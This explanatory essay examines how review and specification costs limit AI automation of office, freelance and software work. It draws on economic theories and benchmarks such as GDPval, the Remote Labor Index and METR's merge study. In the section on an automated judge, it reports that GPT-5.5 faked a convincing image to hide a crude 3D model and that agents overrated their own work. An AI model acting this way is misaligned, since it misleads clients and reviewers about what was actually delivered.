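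The evidence fits the theory but is fairly weak. Ten differently worded prompts produced task orders that agreed substantially but not perfectly, although the main results were similar with all ten. More importantly, we cannot tell from the data whether anyone handed neighbouring tasks to Claude in one go. A person who drafts a letter with Claude, reads the draft and then edits it with Claude looks the same in these records as a person who checks only the final version. Neighbouring tasks are also often alike, so AI may suit both for the same reason. Among tasks that people had mostly delegated outright, the effects were smaller and often not statistically significant. The researchers do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

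### Errors over many steps

Liang's theory is more pessimistic about long tasks. A task consists of n decisions, some share of which are novel, meaning that the AI cannot reliably guess what the person wants. The person has to spend effort on four things: specifying what they want, verifying the output, correcting errors, and decomposing the task into pieces an AI can handle. Liang takes each of these to be proportional to n, so total human effort is

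k × n

where k adds up the effort per decision of all four. A better AI lowers k, but a job twice as long still takes twice the human effort. In Liang's simulations, with 30 percent of decisions novel, k falls from 0.84 to 0.36 when a much more capable AI replaces a weaker one. The unit here is the effort of specifying one decision.

One reason long tasks are hard to hand to AI is that errors accumulate. If an AI gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. At 95 percent per step, the chance is 0.6 percent. To keep an 80 percent chance that each stretch between checks is error-free, a person would have to check the work every 4 steps at 95 percent reliability, every 22 steps at 99 percent, and every 223 steps at 99.9 percent. For any fixed reliability, the number of checks grows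 in proportion to the length of the task.

In the table of chains above, the chain of 100 steps at 99 percent reliability per step takes the least human time, even though it fails nearly two times in three. The person spends about 55 minutes prompting and checking until an attempt succeeds, compared with 25 hours doing the work by hand. A 37 percent success rate is a serious problem only if attempts take a lot of time or money, failures do harm, or the reviewer can't tell a failure from a success.

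Liang also suggests that longer intervals between checks take a lot of engineering effort, because each additional nine of reliability takes about as much effort as the last. But each nine makes the interval about ten times longer, so if Liang is right about the effort, the same amount of work lengthens the interval by more each time.

Liang acknowledges that the theory assumes its main conclusion. It adds up four kinds of human effort, each assumed to be proportional to task length n, so the total is also proportional to n. Liang calls this "essentially bookkeeping". In the simulations, effort grows almost exactly in proportion to task length, but they are built on the same assumptions, so this result was almost inevitable. The theory therefore shows only that if all four kinds of effort really are proportional to length, total human effort stays proportional until every one of them reaches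 zero, with no intermediate stage in which effort grows more slowly than the task.

Several of the assumptions could fail.

If the theory turns out to be wrong, Liang thinks the most likely reason is that AI can learn during a task. Suppose the chance that a decision needs explaining falls as the AI works, to one half at the second decision, one third at the third, and so on. A task of 1,000 decisions would then need about 7 or 8 explanations, compared with 300 if 30 percent of decisions always needed one. A task of 10,000 would need about 10 instead of 3,000. Liang wrote in March 2026 that no current system learned like this, since models take in new text during a task but don't update what they learned in training. That seems too strict for simple cases, because an agent told once to treat 0.01 as a missing value can apply the rule to every later table without further training. But even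 if an agent needed no further explanations, a person would still have to check its work, and the amount of checking would have to shrink too.

The work of checking doesn't always grow with the output. Software tests and computer-checked proofs can leave people with almost no checking to do. Sampling, which Liang overlooks, can also help. A reviewer who checks 300 randomly chosen items and finds no errors can be about 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent, whether the batch contains ten thousand items or ten million. This works for a batch of similar documents but not for a single long argument, where one early mistake can invalidate everything after it.

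If one instruction settles many later decisions, the specification needed may also grow more slowly than the task. Liang accepts this but expects the effect to be limited in practice. The assumption that people know what they want also fails in exploratory work, but this supports Liang's argument, because people have to keep reacting to what the AI finds.

Liang also applies the theory to teams. A person using AI produces more output, which colleagues must then fit together with their own. With Liang's illustrative numbers, AI cuts the effort per decision by 90 percent, but a job of 5,000 decisions finishes only 45 percent sooner. The best team size falls from 100 people to 18. If this is roughly right, much of the saving from AI will go to firms willing to work in smaller groups.

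### Cheap to do, expensive to check

So far a firm has always paid for the checking its AI needs. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, consider what happens when it doesn't. They separate the cost to automate a task from the cost to verify the result. The two costs depend on different things:

c = uncertainty in the task / (computing power × available knowledge)

r = expert's wage × time until feedback / expert's experience

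More computing power reduces c everywhere but doesn't reduce r, which depends on how long it takes to find out whether a result was good. A programmer learns of some errors in milliseconds, whereas a venture capitalist may wait years to learn whether an investment was wise. Experienced people can judge sooner, but they cost more. If an expert with twice the experience checks a result in half the time but earns three times the wage, each check costs 50 percent more.

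AI takes over a task when c is below the human wage. People can afford to verify it when r is below what the firm is willing to spend on safety. These two conditions give four kinds of work, shown here with invented examples.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| AI is cheaper than a person | "Safe industrial zone": a product description that the seller can read in a minute | "Runaway risk zone": pension advice that turns out well or badly in thirty years |
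| AI is more expensive than a person | "Human artisan zone": fitting a kitchen | "Pure tacit zone": choosing which young scientists to back |

The paper's main addition is the runaway risk zone. In the theory of chains, a high r leads a firm to keep people on the job. In the runaway risk zone, the firm uses the AI anyway and skips the check, because it keeps the savings while others bear much of the harm. The illegibility cost then disappears from the firm's accounts even though the underlying problem remains. Low spending on review could therefore mean either that AI output is good or that nobody is checking it.

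Catalini and colleagues expect this zone to grow because AI is taking over the junior work through which beginners like Alice learn to check results. They also warn that using AI to check AI can create false confidence, because both may miss the same errors.

Some of their pessimism comes from their definitions. Once a check becomes measurable, as when a software test replaces a human reader, they count it as execution, so verification is by definition the part that only people can do. The formula for r also counts the expert's wage for the entire wait, on the grounds that the expert remains responsible for undetected errors, although a venture capitalist does other things in the meantime. The theory gives a good reason to expect some unchecked work, but it doesn't estimate the amount well.

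### When the remaining human work becomes more valuable

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) builds on Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In an O-ring job, the value of the output depends on the quality of every task multiplied together, so one bad task lowers the value of all the others.

In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas models a worker who divides a fixed amount of time equally between n tasks, with the quality of each proportional to the time spent on it. When AI takes over a share p of the tasks, the worker has 1/(1 − p) times as long for each of the others. Suppose the worker has 40 hours and spends 4 on each of ten tasks. If AI takes five, the other five get 8 hours each and double in quality, which multiplies the value of the output by 2⁵, or 32. The output would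 therefore keep its original value even if the AI were only half as good as the worker at each task it took over.

Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. They conclude that automating some tasks can raise wages by making the remaining human tasks more valuable. Forecasts based only on the share of tasks AI can do will therefore overstate how many workers it displaces. They also find that firms may automate several tasks at once even if AI improves smoothly, because automating one task changes the return to automating others.

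The example overstates the gain from AI. Quality seldom doubles when someone spends twice as long on a task, and the example assumes that the AI's tasks take none of the worker's time. Suppose that illegibility costs add 2 hours of review for each of the AI's five tasks. The worker then has 6 hours for each remaining task instead of 8, the gain falls from 32 times to about 7.6, and the AI has to be at least two thirds as good as the worker to break even.

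Higher productivity can also mean fewer jobs. Imas notes that if ten workers each learn to make ten times as many calculators and demand stays the same, nine of them lose their jobs. He adds that firms gain most from automating the last human task, because only then can they stop paying the wage. A firm might refuse to spend $10 million to automate one task out of twenty but agree to spend it on the only one left. A reader commenting on the essay concluded that such workers would become more and more valuable, then suddenly lose that value.

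Gans's example in *The Last Ten Per Cent* is a lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents and can spend the time on strategy. Gans thinks the effect on pay becomes harder to predict once full automation is credible, because the lawyer's contribution may be worth more than ever, but the firm has a better alternative to paying for it.

### A sudden switch, thresholds or a lasting human share

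*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which data makes AI better at the tasks it already does and also lets it take on new ones. In the model, people either keep some tasks for good or eventually lose all of them, depending on conditions. Even if they lose all of them, they do so slowly, because the human share falls as a power law in time. For instance, if the share were inversely proportional to time and took 5 years to fall from 20 to 10 percent, it would take another 10 to reach 5 percent.

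| Theory | What happens as AI improves | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Pasquato | Little change, then complete replacement | Illegibility costs leave with the staff |
| Pasquato's formula with b and unequal tasks | Replacement stops at the tasks with a high b | Clients' and owners' costs exceed the saving on some tasks |
| Demirer and colleagues | Slow gains, with reorganisation at thresholds | Checking a chain takes no longer than checking its last step |
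| Liang | Less human effort per step, but still in proportion to the length of the task | AI doesn't learn enough during a task |
| Catalini and colleagues | People stop checking much of what AI does | Human checking cannot keep up with AI |
| Gans and Goldfarb | Firms automate tasks in bundles, and the remaining human tasks gain in value | Qualities of tasks multiply |
| Farboodi and colleagues | People keep a share, or lose it slowly | Automation depends on gathering data |

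The sudden switch seems the least likely outcome for an existing firm, because it requires tasks to be much more alike than they are in any job described so far. A sudden switch is more plausible across a whole industry, if new companies without employees can serve the same customers. That would depend on b, which none of these researchers has measured.

For a single job, thresholds seem more realistic. How far apart they are depends on whether review takes longer when AI does more steps at a time, and Demirer and Liang make opposite assumptions about this. If a check takes 20 minutes regardless of the chain's length, 100 steps at 99 percent reliability need about 55 minutes of human time. If each step adds a minute to the check, they need about five and a half hours, because the person has to repeat the longer check after every failure. That is far less than the 25 hours the work would take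 by hand, but six times as much human time as with the fixed 20-minute check, for the same AI. Researchers have begun to measure review times in office work, though mostly for single tasks rather than for chains of increasing length.

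## Office and freelance work done to a written brief

One of the few measured review times comes from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark that tests whether models can produce the reports, spreadsheets, slides and other files that office workers make. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 mostly digital occupations with large total wage bills, chosen from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, describes one in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote. The model gets the client's request and an Excel price list, and has to look up the relevant World Health Organization standards online.

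OpenAI recruited more experts to grade the results on 220 of the tasks. A grader from the same occupation read the request and its files, then ranked two or more unlabelled versions of the finished work. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Graders may sometimes have guessed which model produced a version, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally gave its name. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round, matching or beating the human version 47.6 percent of the time. Human graders agreed on only 71 percent of comparisons, so even specialists didn't fully share a standard of good work that someone could have put in the prompt.

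The benchmark covers legible work by design. Each prompt gives the full context, and Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge, communication between people, proprietary software or personal data. The model gets one prompt and can't ask questions. Each task also went through an average of five human reviews before any model was tested on it, and few managers check their instructions to colleagues that carefully.

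### What review and redoing cost

Patwardhan and colleagues also worked out what a professional would gain by trying the model first. The professional runs the model once, reviews the output, and does the whole job by hand if the output isn't good enough. On average this takes

model time + review time + (1 − win rate) × human time

The professionals estimated the human time at 404 minutes, and other experts checked the estimate. Monitoring software recorded a review time of 109 minutes while experts graded a task for the first time. The win rate is how often graders preferred the model's version to the human one.

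GPT-5 finished a task in about 4.5 minutes, 90 times as fast as a person, who took 404 minutes. But reviewing its work took 109 minutes, and its win rate was 39 percent, so a person would have to redo the job the other 61 percent of the time. The expected time was therefore 4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404), or about 360 minutes, only 1.12 times as fast as doing the job by hand. With review and redoing included, the cost advantage fell from 474 times to 1.18 times.

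The formula implies that trying the model saves time only if the win rate is above 113.5/404, or about 28 percent. Below that, the professional spends more time reviewing than the successful attempts save. Even if graders preferred the model's work every time, the professional would still spend 109 minutes reviewing it, and the job would go only about 3.6 times as fast. A tenfold gain would require review to take no more than about 36 minutes, even at that win rate.

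These thresholds depend on how long the tasks take people. Elsewhere the paper gives an average of 9.5 hours for the same 220 tasks, which would lower the break-even win rate to about 20 percent and raise the ceiling to about 5.

The professional could keep asking for new attempts until one is good enough, instead of redoing failed work by hand. The expected time is the model and review time divided by the win rate, essentially the r/q that Demirer and colleagues use for a single AI step. Retrying is faster than redoing the work by hand only when the win rate is above the same 28 percent. The paper's results for four OpenAI models show this, with speeds given as multiples of the unaided professional's.

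| Model | Win rate | Counting only the model's time | One attempt, then redo by hand | Retry until one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

A professional who tried GPT-4o first would have finished later than one who didn't use it. The better models took longer to run but saved more time overall.

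Models have improved a lot since then. Brand and Burnham report that graders preferred GPT-5.2's work 50 percent of the time and called it a tie another 21 percent. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9 percent of the time. The tables in OpenAI's later announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, don't include GDPval. The next table applies the same formula to the newer rates, keeping GPT-5's running time and the original 109 minutes of review. It is only an illustration, because the formula counts wins alone and OpenAI now reports wins and ties together. But someone deciding whether to use a piece of work would probably accept a tie.

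| Success rate used | One attempt, then redo by hand | Retry until one succeeds | Review as share of human time, with one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 39% wins | 1.1 | 1.4 | 31% |
| GPT-5.2, 50% wins | 1.3 | 1.8 | 35% |
| GPT-5.2, 71% wins or ties | 1.8 | 2.5 | 48% |
| GPT-5.5, 84.9% wins or ties | 2.3 | 3.0 | 64% |
| Perfect model | 3.6 | 3.6 | 100% |

On these assumptions, a professional using GPT-5.5 would still spend 170 minutes per task, including 61 minutes redoing failed work. A better model could eliminate those 61 minutes, but the other 109 would shrink only if people reviewed less or faster. They may well do so as they come to trust a model, but the remaining errors are probably the hardest to spot.

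### What the formula leaves out

Some of the omissions make AI look worse than it is. Professionals check their own work and supervisors check it again, yet the formula counts review only for the model's output. If human work also needed 109 minutes of review, GPT-5's advantage would rise from 1.12 to 1.2, and a perfect model's would rise to 4.5. Review may also get faster as the professional gets used to a task, and the model's second attempt should be better than its first because the professional can say what was wrong.

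The formula also assumes that a deliverable that loses to the human version is worthless. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review GPT-5's losses, the experts most often judged the work usable but weaker than the human version. They preferred the model's version in another 23 percent of the ratings, and rated it "bad" or "catastrophic" in about 29 percent. If the professional redid only the bad or catastrophic work and used the rest, GPT-5's advantage would be about 2.2 times instead of 1.12.

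Other omissions make AI look better, such as losses from catastrophic failures that review misses. Experts rated about 3 percent of the failures, or nearly 2 percent of all tasks, as catastrophic, a category that includes giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. GPT-5 saved about $55 per task on this accounting. If review missed every catastrophic failure, an average loss of about $3,000 from each would cancel that saving. In medicine or law, a single error could cost far more.

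The formula also leaves out the time spent writing the brief. GPT-5 saved about 44 minutes per task, so a professional who spent 45 minutes writing instructions and gathering files would have finished sooner by doing the work alone. The omission matters less for a manager, who would have to write a brief even if a human colleague did the work.

OpenAI now recommends similar accounting to its customers. In *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026), OpenAI's Sarah Friar advises businesses to add the cost of employee time, review, retries and rework to the price of the model, then divide by the number of tasks that met the required standard. Friar also suggests separately counting results that are ready to use, results that need correction, and tasks that a person has to step in and finish. These counts would show companies how much of the work needs only a partial fix, which GDPval's formula can't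 measure.

### When the brief gets shorter

In one GDPval experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to an average of 42 percent of their original length by removing details such as where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts and struggled in particular to work out the missing context.

Some of these three kinds of detail are harder to replace than others. A model can find the data by reading all the files. It may know the usual approach from its training, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's theory of incomplete contracts would suggest. But if the client has an unusual preference about format, the model can only guess. The researchers gave the short prompts only to GPT-5, so we don't know whether a human professional would have done better or how much newer models have improved.

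The cost formula gives a rough estimate of how much time a good brief saves. On a task that takes a person 404 minutes, each extra percentage point on the win rate saves about 4 minutes on average. If a fuller brief raised the win rate by 10 points, it would be worth spending up to 40 minutes writing it, but only 3 minutes on a half-hour task. So it can make sense to give an AI vague instructions for small jobs and accept more failures.

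### Freelance projects that a client would accept

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, uses projects that clients had paid for. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the team collected 550 projects from freelancers on the platform Upwork and kept 240, including architectural plans, product designs, animated advertisements and data analysis. The average project took the freelancer 28.9 hours and cost $633. A few big projects raise these averages, and the medians are 11.5 hours and $200.

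For each project, the AI gets the brief and the input files. Three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether the AI's work satisfies the brief at least as well, "such that it would be accepted by a reasonable client". The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

This standard is closer to real life than GDPval's, but the projects are still unusually legible. Scale Labs excluded work that requires direct contact with clients, such as tutoring, and work that takes a long time to evaluate. Reviewers also checked that the instructions and materials were complete, so the AI mostly gets the benefit of any conversations the freelancer needed to find out what the client wanted.

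Even so, the best agent in the first results, Manus, scored only 2.5 percent in October 2025. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3 percent and Claude Fable 5 15.8 percent. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported the figure first published for Fable 5, 16.1 percent. Scale Labs' leaderboard lists no higher score and no model newer than Fable 5.

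Some of the increase probably comes from giving the models more time, money and help. In the first round, models had an hour per project and a budget of $30. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave them up to 24 hours, a desktop with over 30 professional programs, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. It also added a second agent to criticise each draft as a demanding client would, because agents tended to overrate their own work. But Opus 4.5 already had more time and better software than the first models when it scored only about 4 percent, so better models probably account for much of the rise since then.

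A low automation rate doesn't necessarily mean that illegibility costs are high. In the first round, 46 percent of the failed projects were of poor quality, 36 percent were incomplete, and 18 percent had technical faults such as corrupt or empty files. (A project could fail in more than one way.) The models produced empty files because they could not yet use the software well enough, not because the clients' wishes were hard to put into words.

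Some of the remaining faults, however, look like illegibility. One client wanted a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5's version was much better than those of earlier AI models, but the prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded, and the Center for AI Safety judged the result unprofessional. A client would probably not think to mention the prongs in the brief, because any jeweller would get them right.

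At this success rate, the price of the model also matters. GPT-5 cost less than a dollar per GDPval task. On RLI, a 15.8 percent chance of replacing a $633 freelancer is worth about $100, but each attempt by Fable 5 could cost up to $150. A client who tried Fable 5 first on every project might therefore lose money, even if checking the results took no time.

### Longer projects were not harder

Forecasters often summarise a model's ability by its time horizon, the task length, in human expert time, at which it succeeds half the time. This assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. GDPval's results fit this assumption, with win rates highest for tasks under two hours and declining steadily for longer ones. But on RLI, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer.

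This is surprising if errors accumulate as described earlier. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of completing a 6-hour project. If a 60-hour project were just ten of these in a row, the model's chance of completing it would be 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 percent. The flat line suggests that the hours a person needs are a poor guide to the number of places where a model can go wrong.

A likely reason is that much of the time in multimedia work is spent on execution. In Brand and Burnham's example, a freelancer took 60 hours to make a 3D model and five animations for a set of earbuds. They think such projects take people so long because of the many fiddly details. An AI model may get through those details in minutes once it can use the software. The models tested still can't do some other jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music or playtesting a game in real time.

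If this is right, illegibility costs may depend more on how many decisions a project requires than on how long it takes. That would fit Liang's theory, in which human effort grows with the number of decisions, especially novel ones. It would also mean that forecasters can't predict from a time horizon alone when AI will take over a 60-hour project in a different field.

The result is tentative, though. Even Fable 5 succeeded on fewer than 40 projects, which is not many for estimating how success varies with length. The Center for AI Safety says the pattern may change as models improve.

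### An automated judge that was too lenient

Review would cost much less if an AI could do it. The Center for AI Safety tried this with a judge built from a frontier agent. The judge opens the AI's and the freelancer's files and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted its threshold until it accepted about 3 percent of the work of four earlier models, in line with the human evaluators, then tested it on two models that had not been used to set the threshold.

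| Model | Accepted by human evaluators | Accepted by automated judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The humans rejected more than half of the work the judge passed, even assuming it passed everything they accepted. A client who relied on it would pay for a lot of bad work. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is more useful for choosing a model to try than for deciding whether to accept a particular result.

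The Center for AI Safety attributes the failures to the judge's limited ability to use professional software. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 had to produce a 3D model and realistic images of it. The 3D model was crude and untextured, so GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture. To catch this, a reviewer has to open the 3D file and compare it with the picture. An AI that can't reliably use the software to do the job often can't use it to check the job either. Catalini and colleagues likewise warned on theoretical grounds that an AI and its AI reviewer may miss the same errors.

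This obstacle is probably temporary, since models are getting better at using computers. But the case shows a risk in calibrating a judge on old models. Their bad work was often obviously bad, and a threshold that caught it let through newer bad work that looked more convincing. GDPval's automated grader came closer to human judgement. It agreed with experts on 66 percent of comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other on 71 percent. OpenAI still doesn't regard it as a full substitute for human graders.

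### Finding the right files

The information for an office task is rarely kept in a neat folder of its own. APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor, tries to reproduce this. Its 480 tasks come from professionals in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and take experts about two hours on average. The agent works in a simulated office full of duplicate files and unrelated, half-finished projects. In one consulting task, the agent must work out which employees of a food manufacturer are most ready for digital training, using folders that also contain material from other projects.

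Brand and Burnham report that the best score in February 2026 was 30 percent, by Opus 4.6. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5 percent and Opus 5.5 at 73.5. Mercor has revised the benchmark since February, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but newer agents are probably much better at picking out the relevant documents from a pile of irrelevant ones. Missing context is therefore a smaller problem than it was, provided somebody has written the context down and the agent can access it.

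APEX-Agents can't easily test work whose success is hard to define in advance, because an AI judge checks each answer against a list of facts that experts have already written. This is more objective than asking which of two reports an expert prefers, but it only works if someone can say exactly what a good answer contains.

The data company Surge AI has tried to go further with a tax benchmark that has incomplete instructions and conflicting records. In one example from its *DAYJOB* (2026), a woman who moved out of her flat in August 2024 asks whether to complete its sale in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that on either date she would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit, but didn't mention that she would stop qualifying at the end of August 2027, which would matter if the sale fell through or dragged on. A good accountant would have raised the deadline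 without being asked, and the client couldn't have put it in the brief because she didn't know about it. Surge AI could test for the omission only because its experts had already thought of the deadline.

### Self-contained tasks and whole jobs

The three main benchmarks differ in several ways that affect how much their scores say about ordinary work.

| | GDPval | RLI | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
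| Origin of tasks | Experts devised them from their work | Real freelance projects | Experts devised them, then made them harder for models |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Material supplied | Only what the task needs | Only what the project needs | Much more than the task needs |
| Judge | Human experts | Human evaluators | AI with a list of required facts |

Brand and Burnham argue that even a perfect score on all three would not show that AI could do whole jobs. Each task starts from a fixed prompt and ends with a single submission, whereas people at work ask what is wanted, show drafts and get feedback. The tasks also leave out the company policies and strategy that employees have to keep in mind. And it isn't clear how far graders judged the work as a paying client would, rather than by how good it looked. Brand and Burnham still expect AI that scores higher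 to be more useful. They think professionals would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do.

This seems right, and the four sources of illegibility help explain why. These benchmarks test some skills that people can't put into words, because a grader can tell that one slide deck is better than another without a rule for it. But they rarely require unrecorded facts, since the necessary information is nearly always in the prompt, in the files or online. The AI submits its work only once, so it never has to respond to preferences that a client forms on seeing a draft. And no task requires it to get information from colleagues who each know part of the answer.

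High scores still help narrow down what people are needed for. GPT-5.5 matches or beats experienced professionals on about 85 percent of GDPval tasks. If firms keep employing people in those occupations, it is probably not because AI can't write a report from a full brief. The reason is more likely to be work the benchmark leaves out, such as working out what the report should be about, or the time firms take to reorganise. Low scores are harder to interpret, because a task can be very difficult even when its instructions are perfectly clear. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) tested models in fields such as chip design and quantitative trading, and the best scored 12 percent.

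OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) provides some evidence on whether benchmark gains carry over to everyday use. It compared GPT-5.6's improvement on GDPval with changes in how business customers used OpenAI's most capable models. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), departments where the model had improved more on the benchmark tended to increase their use faster, but the correlation across 19 departments was only 0.34. That would explain about 12 percent of the variation, and with so few departments it could easily be due to chance. More requests also don't necessarily mean more finished work.

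A benchmark could measure illegibility costs more directly by comparing the total hours people spend on a job with and without AI. One group of professionals would do the job themselves, while another would write the brief, answer the AI's questions, review its drafts and fix what was wrong. It would also help if the reviewers had to keep working with the result, as software maintainers do when they accept someone else's code.

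## Software judged by the people who maintain it

In an open-source project, anyone can read the code and propose changes. A maintainer decides which changes to merge into the program and then has to keep them working. Most projects also have automated tests, small programs that run the code and check that it gives the expected result. A change can pass these tests and still be rejected, because the tests cover only the expected results somebody wrote down, while the maintainer also applies unwritten standards, such as where a new function belongs or how much code a small fix justifies. The share of passing changes that maintainers reject therefore gives a rough estimate of how much the tests leave out.

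Some of what the tests leave out is legible, though. "Add documentation" is a clear instruction, but few tests check whether it was followed. Open-source projects are also more legible than most offices, because contributors tend to discuss their work in public, where an agent can read it.

Until recently the standard benchmark for coding agents was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and requests from 12 open-source projects. The agent gets the code and the report or request, and succeeds if its change passes the tests that came with the original human fix. By August 2025 the leading models succeeded on 70 to 75 percent of the tasks.

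### METR's merge study

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published a study of whether maintainers would accept the changes that pass the benchmark's tests. Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's projects, reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 written by humans. METR didn't tell them which were which, although they may have recognised some of the human changes or guessed from the style. It told them to ignore missing tests, since nobody had asked the agents to write any.

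METR included the human changes to check the maintainers' consistency. The projects had already merged all 47 of them, but the maintainers accepted only 68 percent. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34 percent would become 50 percent.

After this adjustment, merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points lower than test pass rates. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps together imply these averages for the five models:

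| Measure | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Change passes the tests | about 58% |
| Maintainer would merge it | about 23% |
| Maintainer would merge it, adjusted | about 33% |

METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests, even after the adjustment.

The size of the gap is less certain than the figure of 24.2 points suggests. METR's margin of error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68 percent acceptance rate, which comes from only 47 changes. A standard calculation puts the true rate for such changes between 55 and 81 percent, which would make the gap about 16 to 30 points. The gap was clear in all three projects, but it varied from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest changes, so that figure may reflect one person's standards as much as the project's.

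To check whether the maintainers were rejecting changes over minor details, METR also counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80 percent of the way to being mergeable. About 85 percent of the human changes met that lower bar. The models' scores by this measure were still roughly half their test scores, so many of the AI changes evidently needed more than minor fixes.

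### Why maintainers rejected the changes

The maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting a change: it didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its code was poor quality, for instance long-winded or inconsistent with the project's conventions.

The reasons for rejection shifted from one model to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more cases where its code passed and still didn't work properly. Claude Opus 4's merge rate was barely higher than 3.7 Sonnet's, but on many tasks where 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, the maintainers rejected Opus 4's code only for its quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

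So these models seem to have learned to make code work before they learned to follow a project's conventions. We would expect this if developers train models with automated graders, because a test can reward code for working but not for putting a function where it belongs. But a project's conventions are often visible in its existing code, so a model can learn many of them by reading it, and they are probably easier to pick up than a client's private preferences.

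It is much less clear whether the gap was growing. Test pass rates rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted merge rates, which might mean that AI companies were mainly improving what tests can measure. But the standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference was not significant at the 5 percent level. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. This removes only GPT-5, so much of the apparent widening comes from one model with poor code quality. In scikit-learn, the gap narrowed over time.

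### What a repair costs

METR notes that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers normally revise their work after a maintainer comments on it. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of producing mergeable code, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The gap shows how often somebody has to do more work, but not how much.

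METR's *Research Update*, a smaller study from August 2025 and the forerunner of this one, gives a rough idea of how much. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks in two large open-source projects. The tasks came from a trial in which experienced developers worked more slowly with AI than without it. The agent's code passed the human-written tests 38 percent of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the changes and judged that none could be merged as it was.

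The staff estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to bring one of these changes up to standard, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The original programmers had taken about 78 minutes per task. Starting from the agent's version would save 36 minutes on average, before counting time spent on the brief and review. On GDPval, review took about 27 percent as long as doing the task by hand. At that rate, review here would take 21 minutes, reducing the saving to about 15 minutes.

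These are loose estimates by people who hadn't written the original code, and the model was old and run in a basic setup. The faults are still informative. Only four of the reviewed changes had passed the tests, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. A project can write requirements like these once in a standing instruction file that every agent receives, so this part of the gap should be easy to close.

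### What a time horizon assumes

METR is better known for measuring time horizons. Its researchers estimate how long each of more than a hundred software tasks takes a human expert, usually by paying people to do it. They then run a model on every task several times and fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

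METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, but this is an average over very uneven performance. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and success criteria that a program can check. The people who set the human times knew as little about the background as the model did. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelance contractor two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need far less time.

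*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), the METR paper that introduced time horizons, compared outside contractors with the regular maintainers of a code repository on the same work. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor eight hours would take a maintainer between 27 minutes and 1 hour 36 minutes. The comparison covered only a few pieces of work in one repository, so the exact ratios may not apply elsewhere, but it suggests that much of an experienced employee's speed comes from context.

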